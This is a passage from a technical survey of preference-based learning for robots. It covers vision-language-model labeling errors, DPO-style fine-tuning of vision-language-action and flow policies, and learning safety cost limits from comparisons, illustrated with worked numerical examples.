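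To compare the VLM with people, *PRIMT* collected expert labels for 200 pairs of button-pressing attempts. The VLM was generally more accurate when the two clips looked more different, and the language model was generally more accurate when their motion differed more in smoothness. The paper shows these results in a chart for one task, so it is unclear how accurate either model is on a typical pair.

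VLMs have improved since GPT-4o, so these mistakes may have become less common. But Liang and colleagues wrote in 2026 that pretrained VLMs often gave noisy or inconsistent results when asked to score robot videos without further training. That is one reason to train such a model on robot recordings, as they did with Robometer.

### Two ways to be 80% accurate

A VLM's mistakes, like those of the labeler who always picks the ant nearer the goal, can depend on what the clip shows. Suppose a VLM labels 1,000 pairs of attempts to open a drawer. In 800 pairs, one drawer is visibly further open. The other 200 compare a firm grip on the handle with a weak grip on its edge, and the firm grip is always better. Two labelers could both be 80% accurate overall:

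| | Correct on 800 drawer pairs | Correct on 200 grip pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 640 | 160 | 80% |
| Systematic errors | 800 | 0 | 80% |

If the labeling errors are independent, the reward model can still learn to score the firm grip higher than the weak one, by $\log(160/40) = 1.39$. If the errors are systematic, perhaps because the hand hides less of the drawer in a weak grip, every label favors the weak grip, and the robot learns to use it.

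Asking a vision-language model for the same label five times and taking the majority answer raises accuracy from 80% to 94% if its errors are independent, but doesn't help if it makes the same mistake every time. Average accuracy can be 80% in both cases, so researchers also need to report accuracy for each kind of scene.

Suppose a person labels 50 extra pairs drawn at random from the same mixture, of which about ten will be grip pairs. Adding those ten correct labels to the 200 wrong ones still leaves the reward favoring the weak grip by $\log(200/10) = 3.0$. The ten labels are more useful as a check on the VLM. If they show that it is wrong about every grip pair, an engineer can discard its 200 labels for those pairs and train on the ten human ones.

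### Filtering doubtful answers and adding human labels

Some methods let the VLM decline to answer. In a preliminary test, *DAPPER* (2025) asked a VLM to compare a robot's body tilt and height across videos and let it answer that the result was uncertain. The paper warns that VLMs tend to be overconfident, so this option may not catch many mistakes.

Another approach is to change the loss. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) describes mean absolute error as better suited to noisy labels than cross-entropy. If $p$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the labeled winner, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the winner's lead has magnitude $1-p$, while the gradient of the absolute error $1-p$ has magnitude $p(1-p)$. When $p$ is 1%, the two gradients are 0.99 and about 0.01, so under absolute error a label that contradicts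 a confident model has almost no effect. The risk, as with discarding such labels, is that when the model is confidently wrong, the few labels that would correct it have almost no effect either.

*Preference VLM* filters a VLM's labels and supplements them with human labels. The VLM, LIV, scores each frame by its similarity to the goal sentence, and the clip with the higher total score is labeled as preferred. The method keeps labels that agree well enough with the reward model and flips those to which the reward model assigns a probability below 0.1%. A person labels a random sample of the rest, and these labels train both the reward model and a few layers added to the VLM.

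With 1,000 human labels, the method matched PEBBLE with 2,000, but it also used automatic labels, which made up most of a total budget of up to 30,000. Asking people to label random pairs instead of uncertain ones worked less well, though still better than PEBBLE with 1,000 labels. After adapting to one task, the VLM needed 500 human labels on a related task to match PEBBLE with 2,000. The paper calls these labels human but doesn't describe any labelers, so a scripted teacher may have supplied them.

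Without any human labels, preference labels from LIV did not produce meaningful success, and filtering them didn't help much. The filter relies on a reward model trained on the same faulty labels, so it can reinforce their mistakes, as SURF's pseudo-labels can. RL-VLM-F succeeded without human labels, but its VLM writes an analysis before answering, and its images had been cleaned up. Whether human labels are needed therefore probably depends on the VLM and the scene.

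PrefCLM uses human labels more sparingly. An expert compares 15 pairs, and the program keeps only the scoring functions whose answers are similar enough to the expert's. This helped most on two tasks that PrefCLM had not fully solved, quadruped walking and opening a drawer. Each expert answer can affect thousands of later labels because it helps determine which functions produce them. But 15 pairs may not include the situations where a function fails.

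### Whose preferences the labels express

For a goal such as an open drawer, it hardly matters whose preferences the labels express, since nearly everyone would pick the same image. Other goals depend more on the VLM's judgment. In RL-VLM-F's water task, the stated goal is to move the glass close to a target without spilling too many droplets, so the VLM's labels determine how many is too many. Wang and colleagues warn that the VLM's biases may carry over into the reward and the policy, and they suggest checking how the policy behaves before using it where safety matters.

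RL-VLM-F treats the goal sentence as a sufficient description of what the engineer wants. PrefCLM assumes that people want different things from the same task and may not be able to say what they want in advance, so participants in its feeding study could comment repeatedly. Even if a VLM labels every clip consistently, a robot trained on a reward that suits one person's way of eating may annoy another person.

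Torne and colleagues' experiment with folding shorts suggests that even one person's criteria change. At first, the annotator judged whether the robot made each fold. Once the robot folded reliably, the annotator began to judge wrinkles and final alignment. An engineer using a VLM with a fixed goal sentence would have had to notice this change and rewrite the sentence.

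## Preference fine-tuning of vision-language-action and diffusion policies

A vision-language-action model (VLA) learns most of what it can do by imitation. Engineers first train it on a large collection of robot recordings, then on a few hundred demonstrations of its target tasks. This second stage, *supervised fine-tuning*, usually produces a policy that works some of the time. Preference fine-tuning uses comparisons to adjust this policy, whereas PEBBLE and its successors use them to train a policy from scratch.

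Small error rates compound over a long task. If a task takes 50 decisions and one bad decision ruins the attempt, a policy that gets each decision right 98% of the time completes 36% of its attempts, and one at 99% completes 61%. A mistake can also take the robot to positions that no demonstrator visited, where imitation gives it little guidance. Plain imitation makes no use of the robot's failures either. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) add in *GRAPE* that demonstrators have different aims, such as speed or safety, and that a policy copying all of them may serve none of those aims well.

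### Action tokens and flow heads

Most of this work starts from OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion parameters. Each action for its robot arm is seven numbers for position, rotation and the gripper. OpenVLA divides each number's range into 256 bins and picks a bin the way a language model picks a word. Each choice is a *token* with a known probability, so the probability of an action is the product of its seven token probabilities. Many VLAs predict a *chunk* of several actions at once, and the probability of a chunk is likewise the product of its token probabilities.

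Other VLAs, such as π0 and π0.5 from Physical Intelligence, use *flow matching*. The *action head*, the part of the network that produces actions, starts from random numbers and moves them toward an action in small steps (ten in π0.5), predicting the direction to move at each step. A diffusion policy works much like this, removing noise step by step. These heads produce continuous actions without bins, but they have no simple formula for the probability of a given action. Computing it requires tracking how every step stretches or squeezes the space of possible starting points, which takes a great deal of computation.

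### DPO on two action chunks

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs two copies of the policy. One is the policy in training, $\pi$, and the other is a frozen copy of the starting policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For an observation $o$, a preferred chunk $a^+$ and a rejected chunk $a^-$, the loss is

$$\mathcal L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(a^+\mid o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+\mid o)} - \log\frac{\pi(a^-\mid o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-\mid o)}\right]\right)$$

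Here $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss depends only on how far training has moved the two probabilities from their starting values.

Suppose each chunk has two tokens. The frozen policy gives the preferred chunk's tokens probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, or 0.02 in total, and the rejected chunk's tokens 0.4 and 0.2, or 0.08. Training starts from the frozen policy, so the bracket is initially zero and the loss is $\log 2 = 0.69$. If training changes both totals to 0.04, the preferred chunk's probability doubles and the rejected chunk's halves. The bracket is then $\log 2 + \log 2 = 1.39$, and with $\beta = 1$ the loss falls to 0.22.

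The loss is also 0.22 if both chunks fall to 0.01, so DPO shares Contrastive Preference Learning's weakness with actions that nobody compared.

A labeler can compare two answers that a language model gives to the same prompt, but a robot that has knocked over a cup can't go back and try another grip from the same position. Two attempts soon pass through different states, and a bad result may stem from a move made many steps earlier. The five main methods deal with these problems by getting their preference pairs from different sources.

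### Ranking whole attempts

Zhang and colleagues compare whole attempts that start from the same position. Their loss is the DPO formula, but it sums the log-ratios of every step in the attempt instead of using each chunk's log-ratio, so training makes all the steps in the better attempt more likely together.

The choice of $\beta$ matters because these sums are long. An attempt of 100 steps has 700 tokens, so if training raises the probability of every token in the preferred attempt by 1%, the log-ratio grows by about 7. The loss is then below 0.001 with $\beta = 1$, which leaves training almost nothing to correct, but it is still 0.40 with $\beta = 0.1$.

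A program ranks the attempts. It scores attempt $\zeta$ as

$$R(\zeta) = 0.01\,\log \pi(\zeta) + 0.01\prod_i e^{-C_i} + 2\,I_{\text{success}}$$

The first term is the attempt's log-probability under the policy. The last term is 2 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. For the middle term, a vision-language model splits the task into stages, such as grasping a grape, moving it and dropping it in a bowl. GPT-4o then writes a cost function for each stage, such as the distance between the gripper and the grape. If the three stages have costs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the product is $e^{-0.1} \cdot e^{-0.2} \cdot e^{-0.7} = e^{-1.0} = 0.37$.

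Zhang and colleagues say these weights let the three terms contribute comparably. With nonnegative costs, as in their published examples, the stage term can add at most 0.01, while success adds 2. Yet removing the stage term lowered the average success rate in simulation from 43% to 37%, a larger effect than the formula suggests, so the published weights may not be the ones used for that result.

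For the real-robot test, they fine-tuned OpenVLA on 320 demonstrations with a Franka arm and ran it five times on each of 15 tasks. They paired the best and worst attempts at each task, which gave 15 pairs. They then tested each policy ten times on each of 30 tasks, most of them with new objects, backgrounds, actions or wording. Success rose from 32% with supervised fine-tuning to 50% with their method. Ordinary DPO, which compares single steps, reached 39%. The 52% and 58% gains in the paper's abstract are relative.

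An 18-point gain over 300 attempts is too large to be luck. Getting it from only 15 pairs is surprising, although each pair contains hundreds of actions. The gain was smaller when the experimenters reworded the instructions, with success rising only from 45% to 50%, and the arm grasped the right object less often than before (55% against 65%).

In SimplerEnv, a set of simulated copies of real robot setups, one round of fine-tuning raised average success from 30% to 43%, and two more rounds added only two percentage points. The costs can also favor other aims. In the real-robot tests, a version that favored short paths shortened the average attempt from 142 steps to 126, and one that penalized collisions cut the collision rate from 53% to 30%.

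### Marking single actions as good or bad

In *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) present HAPO, which labels actions as good or bad instead of comparing pairs. A person watches the robot and takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets into trouble. The program marks the robot's last ten actions before each takeover as bad, and the person's corrections and the robot's other actions as good. Ten actions last half a second at 20 actions per second, the rate at which they recorded their real-robot demonstrations, and any mistake made earlier than that is marked as good.

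The loss for a single action adapts KTO, a method for language models that learns from separate good and bad answers:

$$\mathcal L = \begin{cases} -\lambda_D\,\sigma(r - z_0) & \text{good action} \\ -\lambda_U\,\sigma(z_0 - r) & \text{bad action}\end{cases} \qquad r = \log\frac{\pi(a\mid o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid o)}$$

The term $z_0$ measures how far the policy as a whole has moved from the frozen copy, so a good action lowers the loss only if it gains more than this overall drift.

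The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ correct a problem with tokens. If an action number runs from −1 to 1, neighboring bins are 0.008 apart and mean practically the same movement. The token probabilities treat a neighboring bin as a different word, just like a bin at the far end of the range. HAPO therefore converts the predicted tokens back to numbers and measures each prediction's distance from the recorded action. If $w$ is one sample's share of the total distance in its batch, the weights are

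$$\lambda_D = 1 - e^{-\beta_D w}, \qquad \lambda_U = e^{-\beta_U w}$$

With $\beta_D = \beta_U = 5$, for example, a good action that the policy misses badly, accounting for 40% of the batch's total distance, gets a weight of 0.86, while one it nearly reproduces, accounting for 5%, gets 0.22. For bad actions the order reverses, with a weight of 0.78 for one the policy nearly reproduces and 0.14 for one it already avoids.

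Xia and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA on expert demonstrations of four tasks in RoboMimic, a simulated benchmark, and then collected 50 attempts per task with a person intervening. Their method, HAPO, raised average success from 40.5% to 48%. Success at making coffee rose from 44% to 60%, which accounted for more than half of the gain, while success at assembling three pieces rose from 44% to 46%. HAPO also improved π0-FAST, a version of π0 that produces tokens, from 68% to 76% on the coffee task and from 64% to 74% at stacking blocks.

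The real-world task was to grasp a square and fit it onto a stick. With 100 demonstrations and 20 attempts with interventions, success rose from 65% to 85% (13 to 17 out of 20), which could be chance. In separate tests, the researchers also moved the stick, changed the tablecloth and changed the stick's color. Across all four conditions, successes rose from 25 to 45 out of 80, which is more convincing.

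Xia and colleagues also tested GRAPE's trajectory loss on their own data, using the timing of interventions to choose good and bad samples. The resulting policy scored 41.5% in RoboMimic, one point above the starting policy, and the loss made π0-FAST worse on both tasks. GRAPE needs two attempts under the same conditions, which Xia and colleagues consider infeasible outside the laboratory. This overstates the difficulty, because GRAPE collected such attempts on a real arm. Interventions can also yield pairs from a single state if the program records what the robot was about to do, as Mo and colleagues' OHP-RL does.

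### A stand-in for the missing probability

All of these losses use $\log \pi(a \mid o)$, which flow and diffusion heads can't easily provide. Liu (2026), in *CrossVLA*, replaces it with the head's own training error:

$$\log \tilde p(a\mid o) = -\frac{1}{4}\sum_{t}\big\lVert v_\theta(x_t, t, o) - (a - x_0)\big\rVert^2, \qquad x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,a$$

Here $x_0$ is a random starting point, $x_t$ is a point on the straight line from $x_0$ to the action $a$, and $v_\theta$ is the direction the network predicts at $x_t$. The sum covers four values of $t$ spread between 0 and 1. An action the network would steer toward has a small error and therefore a high stand-in probability.

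Suppose the action is a single number, recorded as 0.6, and the random start is −0.2. The correct direction is 0.8. If the network predicts a direction of 0.5 at the halfway point, 0.2, the squared error is 0.09. The DPO loss then compares how training has changed this error for the preferred and the rejected chunk. *NORA-1.5* (Hung, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea with one random value of $t$ per pair.

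With this stand-in, the policy can lower its loss by overshooting the action it is supposed to prefer. At $t = 0.125$ the input is mostly noise and carries little information about which of the two chunks it leads to, so the network predicts nearly the same direction $v$ for both. Suppose the start is 0, the preferred action is 0.6 and the rejected action is 0.2. The loss falls as the difference $(v-0.2)^2 - (v-0.6)^2 = 0.8v - 0.32$ grows. This difference is 0.16 when $v$ points exactly at the preferred action, but 0.48 when $v = 1.0$. The loss flattens as the difference grows, which limits the overshoot but doesn't remove it. Liu uses $\beta = 0.1$ and trains for at most 500 steps, which should also keep the policy close to where it started.

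If a diffusion policy adds fresh random noise at each denoising step, every step is a draw from a normal distribution, so the probability of the whole sequence of steps is easy to compute. Engineers can then train a reward model on comparisons and use it to fine-tune the policy with reinforcement learning. Unlike DPO, this method requires a reward model, and the policy tends to exploit that model's errors.

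### Scoring imagined outcomes

Hung and colleagues generate pairs without moving the robot. Their policy, also called NORA-1.5, adds a flow head to an existing VLA with three billion parameters. For an observation from the recordings, they sample several chunks from the policy. A *world model*, a network that predicts what the camera will show after a given action, then estimates the result of each chunk. They score chunk $a$ as

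$$R(a) = -\lVert \hat e(a) - e_{\text{goal}} \rVert_1 - 0.5\,\lVert a - a^*\rVert_1$$

where $\hat e(a)$ is the world model's encoding of the predicted image, $e_{\text{goal}}$ encodes a goal image, and $a^*$ is the chunk the demonstrator actually used. The goal can be the last image of the recording (the *end goal*) or the image one chunk later (the *subgoal*). The higher-scoring chunk in a pair is the preferred one.

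Each term is meant to offset the other's weakness. The world model learned from limited data, so its predictions are noisy. Distance to the demonstrator's action is steadier, but it penalizes other ways of doing the task that work equally well. Suppose chunk A is a predicted 0.30 from the goal and 0.40 from the demonstration, while chunk B is 0.35 and 0.10. A scores −0.50 and B scores −0.40, so B is preferred even though the world model places A closer to the goal.

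The real tests used a Galaxea A1 arm, which the pretraining data did not include, and 1,000 demonstrations collected by remote control. Each policy tried 13 tasks ten times. These are the effects of the different scores:

| Score used to choose pairs | Real arm, 13 tasks | SimplerEnv, scenes matched to real images |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 56.9% | 77.9% |
| Distance to demonstration only | 57.7% | 81.2% |
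| End goal and distance | 61.5% | 82.8% |
| Subgoal and distance | 70.0% | 79.0% |

The score that worked best on the real arm gained only one point in SimplerEnv, and the one that worked best in SimplerEnv gained less than five points on the real arm. The headline results use the best variant for each benchmark, so they somewhat overstate the gains to expect on a new robot, where someone would have to choose a score before knowing which works.

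The real-robot result also doesn't test the loss for flow heads. NORA-1.5 can produce actions through its flow head or as tokens, and tokens worked better on the small real dataset, so Hung and colleagues ran the 13 tasks with tokens and ordinary DPO. Their evidence for the flow loss comes from simulation. They don't report how many preference pairs they used.

With the best score, the arm grasped the correct object in 84% of attempts, up from 72%, and needed an average of 7.0 chunks to reach a grasp, down from 9.7. The gain was larger, at 16 points, on tasks with unfamiliar objects or instructions.

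### Rejected actions from other moments, or from noise

Hung and colleagues still need a judge to choose the winner, but *Enhancing Visual Conditioning via Track-Following Preference Optimization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Chen, Jian and colleagues, 2026) builds pairs with an obvious winner. Chen and colleagues found that OpenVLA relied less on the camera image in failed attempts than in successful ones. They measured this by adding noise to the image and recording how much the predicted action probabilities changed. If they barely change, the policy is mostly ignoring the image.

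Their method, VISTA, trains OpenVLA in three stages:

1. Fine-tune it on demonstrations as usual.
2. Draw the paths that points in the scene will follow over the next eight steps onto each camera image, and apply DPO. The preferred chunk is the recorded one, which produced those paths. The rejected chunk is one recorded at some other moment.
3. Train on the ordinary images again, while keeping the network's internal representation close to what stage 2 produced on the marked images.

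The third stage is necessary because a deployed robot has no drawing of its future motion. Every recorded moment can supply a preference pair, so no one has to collect feedback separately. However, the rejected action chunk usually belongs to a completely different situation, such as closing the gripper when the hand is still far from the cup. Comparing the two chunks teaches the policy to look at the image but teaches it little about the difference between a firm grip and a weak one.

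On LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tabletop tasks, average success rose from 76.3% to 79.4% over 2,000 attempts. Chen and colleagues also used the same training for two kinds of action head on CALVIN, where a policy tries to complete five instructions in a row in an unfamiliar scene. The average number completed rose from 3.31 to 3.34 with a head that outputs tokens and from 3.87 to 4.02 with one that outputs continuous actions directly. They did not test on a real robot.

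Liu makes rejected chunks by adding random noise to the policy's actions, with about 200 pairs for each LIBERO suite. DPO on these pairs reportedly raised OpenVLA's average success from 62.8% to 73.2%, still below the 76.5% published for the fine-tuned model without DPO. Liu attributes the lower baseline in the re-run to decoding settings. In Xia and colleagues' tests, DPO on noisy actions gave the worst result, lowering success from 40.5% to 37%. They attribute this to the lack of real errors, since random noise doesn't resemble the mistakes a robot makes.

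The random seed for the test scenes also seems to have affected this gain. Liu measured the starting policy on one seed and the final policy on three. A second fine-tuned policy, which differed only in how DPO adjusted the weights, succeeded on 62% of the Object suite with the starting policy's seed and 75% with the other two. On the starting policy's seed alone, its average gain was about five points.

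For π0.5, which has a flow head, Liu reports an average gain of 1.15 points over the published results. Adding the reported gains to the published scores gives 100%, 98%, 100% and 94% on the four suites, but the model without DPO had exactly the same scores in the paper's own re-run. So the test shows that the stand-in loss did no harm to π0.5 but gives no evidence that it helped. Fifty attempts per suite were also too few to reveal much about a model so close to perfect.

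### Before and after

The table collects the main result of each study. "Attempts" counts those behind each figure, and the real insertion task combines its four conditions.

| Method | Starting policy | Test | Attempts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAPE | OpenVLA | 30 real tasks | 300 | 32.3% | 50.3% |
| HAPO | OpenVLA | Real insertion | 80 | 31% | 56% |
| HAPO | OpenVLA | 4 RoboMimic tasks | 50 per task, over three seeds | 40.5% | 48.0% |
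| NORA-1.5 | Token output | 13 real tasks | 130 | 56.9% | 70.0% |
| NORA-1.5 | Flow head | SimplerEnv, varied scenes | Two runs | 70.7% | 71.9% |
| NORA-1.5 | Flow head | LIBERO | 2,000, three runs | 94.5% | 95.0% |
| VISTA | OpenVLA | LIBERO | 2,000 | 76.3% | 79.4% |
| CrossVLA | OpenVLA | LIBERO | 200 before, 600 after | 62.8% | 73.2% |
| CrossVLA | π0.5 | LIBERO | 200 | 98.0% | 98.0% |

The three real-robot gains are between 13 and 25 points. Most of the simulated gains are much smaller, partly because LIBERO leaves strong policies little room to improve, while the real tests deliberately included unfamiliar objects and scenes. Flow heads gain about a point or less on LIBERO and SimplerEnv's varied scenes, so the evidence for preference fine-tuning currently comes from policies that output tokens. Xia and colleagues list diffusion policies as future work.

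In all of these studies, a program made the pairs or assigned the labels, and no person watched two attempts and chose the better one. People demonstrated the tasks and, in HAPO, corrected the robot. DPO was designed to learn what people prefer, but here it mostly learns from success checks, cost functions written by a language model, and distance to a demonstration. These scores are easier to produce in large numbers than human answers, but they miss anything the program fails to check.

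### Imitating the extra data instead

Preference fine-tuning usually adds new data as well as a new loss, so some of the gain might come from the data alone. Xia and colleagues tested this by training two imitation methods on the same attempts with human interventions that HAPO used. DAgger imitates a mix of the new attempts and the original demonstrations, and Sirius does the same but gives more weight to the human corrections. In RoboMimic, DAgger reached a 39% success rate and Sirius 39.5%, slightly below the original policy's 40.5%. On the real insertion task, DAgger succeeded in 22 of 80 attempts, compared with 25 for the original policy and 45 for HAPO.

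Imitation also made the robot worse at what it had already learned. After fine-tuning on 20 demonstrations and 20 attempts in altered scenes, DAgger's average on three original tasks fell from 39% to 31%, while HAPO's rose to 45%. Xia and colleagues attribute the difference to the frozen copy in HAPO's preference loss, which keeps the policy near its old behavior. That is plausible, but it means HAPO differs from imitation both in learning from bad actions and in staying close to the frozen copy. Their comparison doesn't include an imitation loss with the same restraint, which would show how much the bad actions contribute.

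GRAPE has no such control because its imitation baseline learned from the 320 demonstrations, not from the robot's own successful attempts. VISTA needs no new data, but Chen and colleagues trained a policy by imitation on a mixture of ordinary and track-marked images, and it did worse than both versions that used DPO. Torne and colleagues likewise gained little from imitating the robot's own successful attempts.

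### Success labels and advantage conditioning

The main competitor to preference fine-tuning is *advantage conditioning*, which starts by labeling each attempt a success or a failure. A value network trained on these labels predicts the chance of success at each moment. If the prediction is 0.5 before a chunk of actions and 0.8 after it, the chunk's advantage is +0.3 and a program labels it "good". If the prediction drops to 0.2 instead, the program labels the chunk "bad". The policy then receives these labels in its instruction, much as Torne and colleagues' policy receives its scores, and at test time the operator always asks for "good".

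Suppose a robot picks up a cup by a firm grip 30% of the time and by the edge 70% of the time. Of the firm grips, 80% lead to a "good" label, and of the edge grips, 20%. By Bayes' rule, a policy that has learned to imitate these chunks perfectly and is asked for "good" uses the firm grip with probability

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3\times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2} = 0.63$$

If the robot collects new attempts with this policy and repeats the procedure, the share rises to 87%.

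The method has practical advantages over DPO. It uses the ordinary imitation loss, so it works with flow and diffusion heads and needs no stand-in probability. It never pushes the policy away from an action, which avoids the overshooting described above. It also needs no pairs, which suits robots, since they can't return to an earlier state. Its weakness is that the value network's mistakes become wrong labels, as the reward model's mistakes do in SURF.

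Xia and colleagues argue that value functions are too unstable and too hard to generalize for large VLAs. Hung and colleagues argue that a label on a whole attempt gives too little information about individual steps. Neither study tested an advantage-conditioned policy. Physical Intelligence trained one, π*0.6, in 2025 for tasks such as folding laundry and assembling boxes, so large value functions evidently can work with enough robot data. GRAPE's 75 attempts would probably be too few to train such a value function.

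No study covered here compares preference fine-tuning with advantage conditioning on the same robot using the same attempts. The closest comparison is Liu's test of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of actions and favors those that score above the group's average. GRPO did worse than DPO, but Liu tested it on only one LIBERO suite and with limited computing time.

Zhang and colleagues tried DPO on pairs of one random successful attempt and one random failure, which raised success in SimplerEnv from 30% to 35%. When they ranked the attempts by the full score instead, success rose to 43%. Choosing cleaner successes and worse failures therefore added more than the success labels did, at least with this loss.

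Comparisons can also supply the labels for a conditioned policy, as in Freeform Preference Learning. On one simulated task, this approach did far better than methods that learned from success or failure.

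## Learning safety constraints from comparisons

When GRAPE penalized collisions, it did so within a score that also rewarded success, so an attempt that hit something could still rank above one that failed. *Safe reinforcement learning* keeps the two apart. Each step has a reward $r$ for progress on the task and a separate cost $c$ for harm, and the policy has to solve

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

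where $d$ is the limit on the expected total cost.

Suppose a warehouse robot can deliver 10 boxes an hour without collisions, or 18 an hour with one collision. If a single reward gives 1 point per box and subtracts 5 per collision, driving fast scores 13 and driving slowly scores 10. Raising the penalty to 9 lowers the score for driving fast to 9, so driving slowly becomes better. But in a second warehouse, where driving fast delivers 25 boxes an hour, driving fast scores 16 and the robot speeds up again. Limiting the robot to an average of one collision in ten hours rules out constant fast driving, however many boxes it delivers, but still lets the robot drive fast for one hour in ten.

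In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) compared penalizing collisions in the reward with using a separate cost, in simulated driving. The reward gave 10 points per unit of distance and subtracted 100 for a collision. Policies trained on it broke the safety rules more often than policies trained with the separate cost. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the separate cost, which also covered speeding and driving too close to other cars, while the reward ignored both.

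### Training a policy under a limit

Most of these methods enforce the limit with a *Lagrange multiplier*, $\lambda$, which is a penalty per unit of cost that the program adjusts during training:

1. Run the current policy and measure its average cost, $\bar C$.
2. Change the multiplier to $\max(0,\ \lambda + \eta(\bar C - d))$, where $\eta$ is a step size. The multiplier rises when the cost is over the limit and falls when it is under.
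3. Train the policy on the reward $r - \lambda c$, and return to step 1.

In the first warehouse, let $\lambda$ start at 0 and $\eta$ be 10. Fast driving scores 18 and slow driving scores 10, so the robot drives fast, and its one collision an hour raises $\lambda$ by $10 \times (1-0.1) = 9$. Fast driving now scores 9, so the robot drives slowly. With no collisions, $\lambda$ falls by 1 each round until it reaches 7, when fast driving scores 11 and the robot drives fast again. Over many rounds the robot drives fast one round in ten, so it averages 0.1 collisions an hour, which is the limit.

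Real policies change more gradually, but they can also swing above and below the limit. In *TraCeS*, Low, Gong and Kumar (2025) found that policies trained this way sometimes ended up over the limit even when training used the true cost.

### Which clip is safer, and which is safe

When nobody can write the cost by hand, a labeler can watch two clips and say which is safer, ignoring how well the robot did the task. The Bradley–Terry formula then applies with the sign reversed, since a lower total cost $C$ should win:

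$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \text{ safer than } \sigma^2] = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(C_2 - C_1)}}$$

When someone judges which of two clips is better overall, the answer mixes safety with everything else. Freeform Preference Learning could separate safety by making it one of its named axes. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) instead tries to extract the safety standard shared by users with different goals. In its six simulated environments, a program answers comparisons using a reward for one user's goal plus a safety reward common to all users.

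Comparisons alone cannot determine the cost limit that separates safe from unsafe behavior. Suppose a robot arm passes a person three times, at 50 cm in clip A, at 20 cm in clip B, and brushing the person's sleeve in clip C. The labeler says that A is safer than B and B is safer than C, and the model learns costs of 1, 3 and 5. Costs of 101, 103 and 105 would fit the answers equally well. A labeler who thinks 20 cm is fine and one who thinks it is far too close would both give these answers.

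Comparisons between clips don't determine where the safety limit lies, but labeling single clips "safe" or "unsafe" does. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) treat each label as a comparison with an imaginary clip exactly at the limit, whose cost is set to 0. The probability that a clip is safe is then $1/(1+e^{c})$, where $c$ is its learned cost. If clips A, B and C start with costs of 1, 3 and 5, and the labeler calls B safe and C unsafe, the best fit that preserves the differences between costs subtracts 4 from each, giving −3, −1 and 1. If the labeler instead calls A safe and B unsafe, it subtracts 2, giving −1, 1 and 3.

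Once 1,000 clips are ranked, a binary search finds the boundary with at most ten such labels, provided the labeler is consistent.

### When the learned cost is too low

A learned cost model can rank every attempt correctly and separate safe from unsafe, yet still make a policy that violates the constraint appear safe. Suppose the cost limit is 20, and a policy's ten attempts include eight with a true cost of 5 and two with a cost of 100. The average is 24, over the limit. The model might give the eight safe attempts a cost of −2 and the two unsafe ones a cost of 4. With a learned limit of 0, it classifies every attempt correctly, but the average is −0.8, so the policy appears to satisfy the constraint. The multiplier then falls and the policy takes more risks.

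Li and colleagues argue that the Bradley–Terry model often underestimates average safety costs because the true costs often include a few very large values, while the model tends to learn a more symmetric spread. Large values can occur because a robot that hits one obstacle is more likely to hit others soon afterward.

PbCRL requires the learned cost of unsafe attempts to exceed 0 by a margin called the *dead zone*, $\delta$. With $\delta = 1$, an unsafe attempt whose learned cost is 1 produces a gradient of magnitude 0.50, compared with 0.27 without the dead zone, so training pushes its cost higher. While the policy trains, PbCRL also adjusts $\delta$ to bring the share of attempts predicted to be unsafe closer to the share labeled unsafe.

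They tested PbCRL on simulated navigation tasks in Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark in which each collision costs 1. Every method that learned the cost had 20,000 queries per task, which a program answered from the true cost. The table shows the average true cost per episode:

| Task | Limit | True cost known | Bradley–Terry model | PbCRL | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 20 | 20.7 | 27.0 | 18.5 | 8.2 |
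| Push a box | 35 | 36.2 | 41.9 | 34.9 | 20.1 |
| Press a button | 40 | 38.3 | 50.8 | 37.5 | 4.3 |

The Bradley–Terry model, which also had safe/unsafe labels, led to policies 20% to 35% over the limit. Those policies met the limit according to the learned cost, so nothing in training would have revealed the problem. The model's accuracy didn't reveal it either, since on the button task the model classified 82% of attempts correctly and PbCRL classified 80%.

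RLSF, a method from Chirra and colleagues, instead overestimated the cost. Its policies were so cautious that they earned a return of 5.8 on the goal task, compared with 23.4 for PbCRL.

A policy counts as safe in these results if it stays within the limit, which PbCRL's policy did on the goal task while averaging 18.5 collisions per 1,000-step episode. Li and colleagues assume that the labels contain no mistakes. In a test of four dead-zone sizes before the adjustment phase, the best size was the one whose learned costs most resembled the true costs. That comparison isn't possible when the true cost is unknown.

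### Saying how much worse

Another remedy is to ask people how far apart the good and bad attempts are. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, have the user sort attempts into groups, such as good, bad and very bad. The user also estimates the gaps, for example that the step from bad to very bad is four times the step from good to bad. The formula subtracts a margin $m$ from the better attempt's score:

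$$P[\tau_i \succ \tau_j] = \frac{e^{R_i - m}}{e^{R_i - m} + e^{R_j}}$$

Here $R$ is the attempt's average reward per step, multiplied by a constant. A lead of 2 in $R$ gives a predicted preference of 88% with no margin but 29% with a margin of 2.9, so training with the margin has to widen the lead.

Sorting also saves effort because every pair of attempts from different groups counts as a comparison. Sorting 180 attempts into three groups of 60 yields 10,800 comparisons.

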